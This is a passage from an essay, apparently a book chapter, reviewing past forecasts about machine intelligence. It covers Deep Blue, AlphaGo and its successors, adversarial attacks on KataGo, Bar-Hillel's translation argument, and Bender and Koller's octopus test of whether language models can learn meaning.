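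Dreyfus had some evidence for this approach but missed its importance. He observed in a footnote that programs without heuristics, or rules of thumb, had done at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess. Belle's success gave strong evidence that deeper search more than compensates for a lack of chess knowledge, but AI researchers were also slow to accept the idea, according to *Computer Chess and Search*.

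### What Deep Blue did

*Deep Blue*, by the machine's designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), describes a computer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, each able to search at least 2 million positions a second. One processor searched the top of the tree and passed positions to the others, which searched a few levels further and left the last few levels to the chips. During the 1997 match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it typically searched every line about 12 half-moves deep.

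Deep Blue followed some lines much further than others. The designers wanted the search to be highly uneven, partly because a human player, Mike Valvo, had beaten Deep Thought in a correspondence match by looking deeper than the machine. When one side made a threat that left the other with only one good reply, Deep Blue gave the line credit. Once a series of such moves had built up enough credit, the program searched that line more deeply. In exchange, the designers accepted a search that was about two half-moves shallower elsewhere.

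Deep Blue's evaluation function had more than 8,000 features, including pins, passed pawns and trapped pieces. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in February 1996. Afterwards the team decided the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation, tuning it largely by hand. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin advised the team. Some of the new features addressed weaknesses Kasparov had exposed. Deep Blue also drew on a book of openings and a database of grandmaster games.

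In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. Christopher Chabris recounts in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov won the first game but lost the second to play of great strategic subtlety, resigning in a position that he learned the next day he could have drawn. After three draws, he apparently mixed up his opening moves in the last game and lost in 19 moves. The match showed that a machine that could do nothing but play chess could beat the world champion. Hofstadter had predicted that no such machine would be able to beat everyone. But a one-point margin over six games like these does not show that Deep Blue was the better player.

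Kasparov hinted that a person had intervened in the second game, saying that the machine "makes decisions that still cannot be made by any computer". The appeals committee and almost all independent observers found no cheating. Kasparov had inferred a human mind from the quality of the moves, and Chabris thinks other experts would have made the same mistake. Deep Blue played White in the second and sixth games. Chabris says chess masters shown those games without the players' names would guess that a grandmaster had played White and a computer Black.

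"Brute force" describes the scale of Deep Blue's search well enough. Chabris estimates that human players examine about one position a second, and Deep Blue's designers made it examine every line to a minimum depth to guard against simple errors. But the term leaves out the credit system and the thousands of features that chess experts helped to choose. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, by the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), argues that no machine could play good chess by searching everything, and that Deep Blue owed more to chess knowledge than to speed. He is right about exhaustive search, but he underestimates how much a program can skip on purely logical grounds, as alpha-beta pruning does.

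Deep Blue could use its chess knowledge only to play chess. Davis pointed out that the 1996 version could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one.

### How people explained the result

Hofstadter had revised his view in February 1996, after the earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought", he said, but now he realised that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. He still held that the machine does not think, but the activities he now considered out of reach without thought were music and literature, which he said require a soul.

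Davis agreed that the 1979 prediction had turned out to be wrong but defended the idea behind it. He argued that Kasparov won the 1996 match by stepping outside the game to work out where the machine was weak. The following year, the engineers did this by studying their machine's losses and changing its evaluation function. Deep Blue still could not do it for itself, but it won without that ability.

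The linguist Noam Chomsky compared a computer beating a grandmaster to a bulldozer winning an Olympic weightlifting contest. He accepted that the machine could win, and denied only that we could learn anything interesting about people from its victory. One could take this view without being a sceptic about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a 1999 message, *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, that it was "simply brute force that crushed Kasparov" and that the feat could not be compared to cognition. He expected machines far more intelligent than people, so he evidently did not think that Deep Blue's lack of cognition limited what AI could achieve.

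John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, was disappointed for a different reason. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review for *Science*, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies. Tournament programmers had dropped two human methods: discarding unpromising moves early, and rejecting a move because a similar one had turned out badly in a parallel position. People also analyse parts of the board separately, and nobody yet knew how to make computers do that effectively. McCarthy conceded that examining every move had made the programs play better, but complained that it had taught researchers little they could use on harder problems.

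For example, he expected that on a chessboard 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as usual but programs would be unable to search deeply. Arithmetic supports his claim about search. If the wider board offered 140 legal moves instead of 35, the ideal depth of a search through 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions would fall from nearly 14 half-moves to about 10. He also noted that programs were weak at Go, where a position can have up to 361 legal moves.

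In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) writes that he had told his students the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. After the match he agreed with the commentators that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but thought their usual reason, that it searched "blindly" and did not understand the position, was a bad one. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, because otherwise the intelligence is left unexplained. A truly intelligent computer would therefore look just as blind to anyone who inspected its computations, and so would a brain to anyone who looked only at single neurons.

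As an example, he supposed that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others the grandmaster has studied. We call this insight because the right position simply comes to mind. If a computer did the same thing, we would see it laboriously checking all 10,000 and call it mechanical.

McDermott's argument counters the inference that a system cannot do anything intelligent just because each of its steps is blind. It does not show that such a system understands anything. McDermott added that an explicit procedure is intelligent too if it gives essentially the same results as a person's unconscious one. Searle would reject this, citing his Chinese Room argument, but that argument is about inner understanding and gives no reason to expect worse chess.

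Facts about how a machine works can still help forecast its behavior. A program that searches to a fixed depth can suffer from what programmers call the horizon effect, in which it gives up pawns and pieces only to push an unavoidable loss beyond the last move it examines. Hsu and colleagues describe this as a form of chess suicide that even the weakest human players avoid. At the end of the second game in 1997, Deep Blue overlooked a long sequence, including several quiet moves, that would have let Kasparov draw. That kind of mistake is to be expected from a machine that reserves its extra depth for threats and forced replies, although Kasparov missed the draw as well. Knowing what the search leaves out helps predict both weaknesses, whereas calling the search "blind" would not have helped anyone find them.

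McDermott thought Deep Blue lacked breadth, since it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. The commentators who said that its method would not carry over to such tasks were largely right. Van Gelder explained why: the rules of chess fix every option and nothing outside the board matters, while in a conversation nobody can list the possible replies or say in advance what might be relevant. The programs that now hold conversations learned from text and do not search a game tree. But the critics were wrong to think that a method without understanding could not win at chess.

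Knowing that Deep Blue's method would not transfer was also little help in predicting how soon another method would appear. In 1997, Van Gelder guessed that machines with common sense might be centuries away. His main example of common sense was ordinary conversation, and ChatGPT appeared 25 years later.

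## Go: from "needs intuition" to AlphaGo and its weaknesses

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people who thought machines could not win by calculation alone began citing Go as their example. Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

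Go programs were then very weak. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals from Taiwan each gave Handtalk, the world's leading program, an 11-stone head start, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

### Why the chess method failed

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. At Deep Blue's speed of about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions in three minutes, a Go program without pruning would see between four and five moves ahead, since

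250⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁹ and 250⁵ ≈ 9.8 × 10¹¹.

Ideal alpha-beta pruning would double the search depth in Go to almost 9 half-moves, compared with almost 14 in chess. Each further half-move would multiply the work by about 16 in Go and about 6 in chess. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a Go program would gain a half-move about every eight years and a chess program about every five.

Looking nine moves ahead would still be useful if the program could judge the positions it reached. But every stone in Go is worth the same, so counting them is little help. A position's value depends on which groups of stones will survive, and that may not become clear for another hundred moves. The computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto called judging positions the bigger problem in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014).

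### What people forecast

The best-known forecast comes from a 1997 *New York Times* article by George Johnson. He looked back on it in 2016 in a piece that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told him that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Johnson wrote that a decent program would have to recognise subtle patterns and use "the kind of intuitive knowledge that is the hallmark of human intelligence".

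Johnson reasoned that Go has too many continuations for speed alone to be enough, and that a program would therefore need something like a human player's feel for the board, which seemed very far away. Some later forecasters relied on only one of these points, and others used neither.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, rejected the argument that Go requires too much computation to search. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reports that in 2007 he proposed to master the game by brute force. He expected a program of world-champion strength within ten years, and one did appear in that time, but it used a different method.

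Other researchers were already making progress with Monte Carlo tree search. In the simplest version, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many thousands of times, and favors moves that lead to more wins. It needs no evaluation function. In 2009 Fuego, a program of this kind, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board. Schaeffer and his co-authors called it a "know-nothing machine" and expected such programs, with a little added knowledge, to match Go's grandmasters eventually. Schaeffer had once thought this would not happen in his lifetime, but he changed his mind because the programs were winning, even though they understood no more about Go than before.

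In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom extrapolated from the recent progress of amateur-level programs, about one rank a year, and estimated that a program might beat the world champion in about a decade. When DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its program AlphaGo in January 2016, experts were still predicting at least ten more years (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, had agreed to play AlphaGo in March and said he was confident of winning.

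So nearly everyone was too pessimistic, including people who used trends and said nothing about minds. But Bostrom's estimate was wrong by about eight years and Hut's by about eighty. The argument that Go required too much search ruled out only Deep Blue's method, and nobody has mastered Go that way. To predict a hundred years, a forecaster also had to assume that engineers would find no other way for a machine to pick out good moves.

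### How AlphaGo chooses a move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. One of them, the policy network, assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. The team first trained it on 30 million positions from human games on an internet server, adjusting its weights to make the move the person played more probable. (Next-token training does the same with text.) On positions held back from training, it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44%.

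The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. Without using any search, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. At first the team trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. So they generated 30 million games of self-play and trained it on a single position from each. The network then predicted results almost as accurately for new positions, with an error of 0.234, as for the training positions, with an error of 0.226.

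During a game, AlphaGo explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. Move A has Q = 0.55 and P = 0.4, and the search has tried it 99 times, so its total is 0.55 + 0.4/100 = 0.554. Move B has Q = 0.50 and P = 0.2, but the search has tried it only once, so its total is 0.50 + 0.2/2 = 0.60. The search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.50, its total falls to 0.55 after two more tries, which is below A's 0.554, and the search goes back to A.

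When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. When the search ends, it plays the move it has tried most often. For P, the move probabilities that guide the search, the team used the network that imitated people, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Their tentative explanation is that people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

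AlphaGo's policy network does something very like the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do. AlphaGo is therefore a better counterexample to his claim than Deep Blue, which won largely by "counting out".

Johnson's claim that Go needs intuition also looks different from the same claim about chess. If intuition means judging at a glance which moves deserve attention, strong play on a full-sized board may well require it, and the mistake was to think that machines would lack it for a century. If it means having a feeling about the position, then unless AlphaGo has such feelings, its play shows that Go does not require intuition.

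### The matches of 2015 to 2017

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Silver and colleagues note that it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but it did not use less computation. Running a neural network takes far more computation than adding up chess features, and the version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

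AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4 games to 1 in March 2016. In the second game, its 37th move, on the fifth line from the edge, surprised the professional commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. DeepMind said AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a person playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, but the search had found that it was good. The move was evidence against the view that AlphaGo could only imitate the games it had learned from. In the fourth game, Lee found an equally unlikely move, the 78th, and AlphaGo kept overestimating its position for several turns as that position got much worse.

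In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, according to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*. Andy Okun, who was at the event, reported that this version needed a tenth of the computation used by the version that played in Seoul.

Hut admitted that he had been "way off". Johnson had written in 1997 that defeating a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing", but in 2016 he no longer thought so. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave him two reasons: AlphaGo needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few, and it could not generalise even to games like Go with different rules.

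DeepMind's next programs partly addressed her criticism. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves, and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then used the same procedure to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only the game it had learned. AlphaZero also needed millions of games to learn, so Mitchell's point about examples still applied.

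### Is it only search?

Search matters a great deal to these programs. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. But the program that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, so AlphaGo Zero's network alone, choosing each move without looking ahead, played at about the level of a professional. This weakens the objection that these programs are still just search programs with better shortcuts.

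DeepMind researchers led by Anian Ruoss went further in 2024 with a chess program that does no search when it plays. They trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, on positions from 10 million games. In blitz games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only about 2300. Stockfish, a chess program that does search, had scored every move in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a network can absorb much of what search discovers and apply it to new positions, but not that such a network could have been produced without search.

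In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could recover concepts defined by chess programmers, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity. For many concepts it could, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. This is evidence that the network represents these concepts, but information can be present in a network without affecting its moves.

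Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human games did not contain. They chose positions that illustrated these concepts and showed four grandmasters the moves AlphaZero preferred. All four then found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. The sample was small, and practice may account for some of the gain. Still, it is hard to see what the grandmasters could have learned from a program whose skill lay only in examining more positions than they could.

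On the intermediate view described earlier, understanding depends on what a system has inside it. By that standard, these studies give some reason to think AlphaZero understands chess. They provide no evidence about whether it has experiences.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The best evidence for the sceptics came in 2022, when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

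The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it. In the second, much more serious attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones.

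Go programmers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of times the program explores a line of play before it moves. KataGo is much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits a move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

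People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90% of his games. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions of this kind. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network with 1,600 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

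Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was Wu's, after more than twice as much training. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

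| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu's training positions (December 2023 network) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's training positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
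| The same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The attacker trained separately against the nine-round defender won almost no games once the defender searched more, and every defended program reliably beat the attacks it had trained against. But no defended program withstood new attacks. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly, and none is much harder to defend against than another.

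### Did "it does not understand Go" predict this?

Nobody seems to have predicted the ring attack. Wang and colleagues write that they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary that exploited it. As far as they know, nobody had used it against KataGo before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been playing with the program since 2019. They did expect to find some weakness, because perfect play is out of reach and other researchers had already fooled image classifiers and simulated robots in similar ways.

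There had been warnings about Go programs in particular. In 1998 Müller gave The Many Faces of Go, then one of the best programs, a 29-stone head start and won. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* contrasts this severe test with ordinary tournament games between programs, which hid much of the game's complexity. Neural-network programs later had trouble with "ladders", long forced chases that beginners learn early on, and KataGo handles them only because Wu added a separate hand-written module. A sceptic who knew all this could reasonably have forecast in 2016 that even a champion program would fail in some positions a novice could handle.

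If "it does not understand Go" means that the program has no general rule for telling when a group is in danger, the claim predicts failures in unusual positions, and the ring attack produced such failures. What happened next supports the claim even more, because a novice can guard against the trick after hearing about it once, while KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to variations. But the claim doesn't predict which positions will cause trouble, or how often an opponent can bring them about. People had also used much the same idea to forecast that programs would not beat professionals in ordinary games, which programs now win easily. And if the claim means that the program has no inner experience of the game, it gives no reason to expect trouble with rings in particular.

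More specific explanations have been easier to test. Wu suggested that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the stones as very safe. He also proposed that convolutional networks might be at fault because they learn to judge safety locally. Tseng and colleagues tested that idea with their transformer, which also lost to the ring attack. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, which are therefore unlikely to be exposed. If they are right, programs that train against a varied population of opponents should be harder to beat this way.

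## Words without the world: from machine translation to the octopus test

Unlike playing Go, translating requires knowledge of the world beyond the board. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first machine translation researchers, thought this put good automatic translation out of reach. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) makes the case with a very short story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

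"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have a different word for each. People who read "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box choose the enclosure without thinking, because they know the rough sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make the same choice. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle what a word means by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge with them, but that a computer could process the whole book and still not know the size of a toy box.

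Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine that knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. He granted that one could imagine a machine doing the same, but nobody had a serious proposal for how.

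Today's leading chatbots translate the sentence into French with *parc* (playpen) rather than *stylo* (writing pen), and can explain the choice by the sizes of the objects. The example is famous, so translating it correctly proves little by itself, but they also handle most newly written sentences of this kind. Bar-Hillel was right that the story alone does not say which pen is meant, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia and the rules for using it. Language models learned the relevant knowledge from other text during training.

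Bar-Hillel's practical advice lasted much longer than his impossibility claim. He warned of an "80% fallacy", in which early progress makes the rest look easy. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program leaves only four words ambiguous, with three renderings each, 3⁴ = 81 remain, and the job seems nearly finished. But Bar-Hillel expected the remainder to take many times the effort already spent, and recommended that a human editor correct the output. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". For decades this looked right. Human editors have not disappeared. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes translators losing work after ChatGPT appeared and getting offers to correct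 machine output for less pay.

### Form and meaning

Bar-Hillel doubted that anyone could program a computer with knowledge of the world. Sixty years later, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a computer could not learn meaning from text either. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

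M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. One pair might join "It's cold in here" to the speaker's wish that somebody close the window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Listeners do this using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts (in this example, that the temperature is low), and their guesses about the speaker.

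Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contains expressions but no intents, so it includes no examples of the pairs in M. They conclude that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it is trained on. This is a version of the problem of grounding, the connection between words and things outside language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises the worry that an ungrounded system's representations can gain meaning only from an outside interpreter.

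Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and he learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

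O does well while A sends small talk. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B would improve it. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. O has no idea what she is talking about. The authors write that he would fail the Turing test at this point if A lived long enough to notice.

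They also imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model is given no compiler, sample inputs or outputs. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They say it would be unfair to ask the model to run a program, because nothing in its training shows what running one involves.

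Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants in an English-speaking environment learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not from recordings. They infer that machines should not be expected to learn meaning from form alone either. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but much weaker evidence about a machine that reads more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes. Language models have since learned to write fluent German without this kind of interaction.

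### What the argument predicts

Most of the paper concerns what a language model could learn, and someone who accepts its definition of meaning may accept that conclusion however well the model performs. But Bender and Koller also made predictions about performance. John Searle had assumed in his Chinese Room that a system could give perfect answers without understanding, whereas they thought that a system trained only on form would eventually fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

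Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, points out that this claim commits Bender and Koller to little. They claim only that there is some test the system will fail, so no number of passes can refute them. When OpenAI asked people to tell news articles written by its model GPT-3 from real ones, they were right only 52% of the time. Bender replied that human abilities extend far beyond journalistic prose, which is true, but she could give a similar reply after any other success. Michael also warns against the opposite mistake of treating the catapult and bear examples as the test itself, when Bender and Koller meant them to show what O's training lacks.

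Researchers had begun to build translation systems by training on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such a system became as accurate as one trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested that the result might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding, which would leave their claim about meaning intact.

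### Bears, sticks and three plus five

In two appendices, Bender and Koller tested their argument on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. They wrote a prompt in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only sticks, asks a survivalist what to do, and printed the first five completions without selecting among them. In one, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Others told him to go back to civilisation for a gun, to hold the sticks overhead until his heart stopped, and to strap them to his chest. The remaining one began with the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news report about a three-foot grizzly. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but not what those words meant.

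They then gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions contained a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth contained none. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

That forecast failed almost immediately. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the prompts to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, and Michael reports that it got the arithmetic right. With some coaxing, it also gave reasonable advice about the bear. GPT-3 was then a base model, trained only to predict the next token, so it fit Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. It may have recalled the answer to such a common sum, which would make this weak evidence of skill at arithmetic, but Bender and Koller had said that such a model could not solve the problem.

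The bear result is less clear. Michael notes that GPT-3's training text almost certainly included advice on handling wildlife, while the story was about B's ability to deal with something new. Branwen also had to design the prompt carefully, so GPT-3 would have been little use to A in an emergency. Today's chatbots don't need a carefully designed prompt. They generally say not to run when asked the question as A might put it, and they give different advice for different kinds of bear. They can also discuss what the sticks are good for and suggest improvements to a coconut catapult.

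Michael objected, more convincingly, that the GPT-2 trials did not measure what the model could do. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with a sum may be a story in which somebody gets it wrong. One of its completions turns into a conversation between characters from the film *Frozen*. Writers also do not mention facts in proportion to how common they are. They mention black sheep because most sheep are white. A model may therefore have learned something that does not show when it predicts likely text. Developers later used post-training to change how models respond to questions, which made it much easier to tell whether a model lacked an ability or was not using it.

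### Whether chatbots are still pure language models

A defender of the octopus argument could say that it never applied to today's chatbots, because post-training uses more than string prediction. The paper supports this reading. Bender and Koller say their arguments do not cover systems trained on reading-comprehension data, where people have marked how pieces of text relate to each other. They also accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of successful conversations, to the extent that this extra data reflects what speakers intend.

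Chatbots now train on data of these kinds. Raters reward answers that do what a user wanted, which is at least indirect evidence of intent. Many models learn from captioned images, the kind of training Bender and Koller thought would help a model say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. A programming model may get its reward by running code, which supplies the inputs and outputs missing from their Java example. Tool use, by contrast, does not require training on anything but text.

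A chatbot's success therefore does not refute the claim about learning from form alone, but for the same reason, the claim gives no reason to expect a chatbot to fail. Anyone who uses the octopus test to predict what the next commercial system won't be able to do has to explain why the exemptions in the original paper don't apply.

Bender still holds that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are "only manipulating linguistic form". In *🎯🦜* (2026), the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio defends a similar view of chatbots that use tools. He argues that being able to look up whether a train has left makes a chatbot more useful but changes little at the level of meaning, because the timetable reaches it as more text. He may be right about meaning, but a passenger asking about the train needs the lookup to get a reliable answer.

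### How much of the world is in text

Critics of the octopus story also objected that O sees too narrow a range of text. Two people's messages about their evenings would tell him very little about bears, whereas the web contains wildlife advice, accounts of attacks, engineering manuals and arguments about catapults, much of it written for readers who have never seen the things described. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, since O can listen for as long as he likes. They argue that people constantly want to say new things, so he would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that can generalise does not need a stored reply for every message, and whether it can generalise has to be tested by experiment.

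Michael supposes that O has learned from conversation where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words refers to. O then visits A, who shows him an example of each extreme. O can now pick out lavender, though nobody has shown him that colour. Michael's view is that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. In the online discussion of the paper, Bender allowed that a "toe hold" outside language, combined with the structure of text, could take a system a long way.

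Java code may contain such a toehold in its unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the right result. For example, `assertEquals(square(4), 16)` checks that `square(4)` gives 16. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Michael replies that next-token training already provides an incentive to interpret them. To predict what comes after `assertEquals(square(4),`, a model has to work out the square of 4 or find some other way to get the same answer.

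Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised this dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can use an idealised source of assertions to check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if it can build representations that reveal which expressions are equal.

Suppose first that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in a language of sums. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order. To represent "2+6", it asks whether each string in turn has the same value and records the position of the first one that does. "5+3" gets the same number because its first match is the same string, and in general two expressions get the same number exactly when their values are equal. Merrill and colleagues use this procedure to prove that assertions are enough for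 languages of this type.

The proof fails for languages with variables, because the value of `x` depends on what the program did earlier. The counterexample is a family of languages, each with a hidden constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and programs that test whether n < M. If the learner has checked every n up to 1,000 and found them all smaller than M, M could still be 1,001 or infinity. However many cases the learner checks, it could take a larger n to distinguish a finite M from an infinite one, so no finite set of assertions lets the learner build a representation that is right for every n.

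This is a real limit on learning from assertions, but a programmer who had run a finite number of these programs would face the same limit when predicting the result for a new n. It therefore does not show that contact with the world would have helped, or identify a task at which a language model should do badly. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, although they expect its complexity to make the problem harder, if anything.

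Other researchers were reluctant to treat the failures of existing models as a permanent limit. In the section on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues agreed that the best models of the time lapsed into incoherence that made them look like parrots. But they found no definitive reason to think that future models could not understand language, and said scepticism on that point might be "premature".

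Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a more specific example in a January 2022 podcast interview. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this, because no text contains the information. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. People rarely write down that exact fact, but they do write about trays, carts, friction and spilled drinks, and a model can combine what it learns from those descriptions. Some later models may have been trained on discussions of LeCun's example, so variations on it are a fairer test. Current models handle ordinary variations well.

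LeCun's broader view is that language models are useful but not a route to human-level intelligence, partly because he thinks text is a poor source of the physical knowledge that animals and people acquire by observation. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. A chatbot's correct answer about the table is little evidence against his view, since saying what will happen to a cup is easier than carrying one across a cluttered kitchen. His 2022 example concerned only what a model could learn to say, but experiments with robots could test the broader view.

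### "Stochastic parrot" as a description

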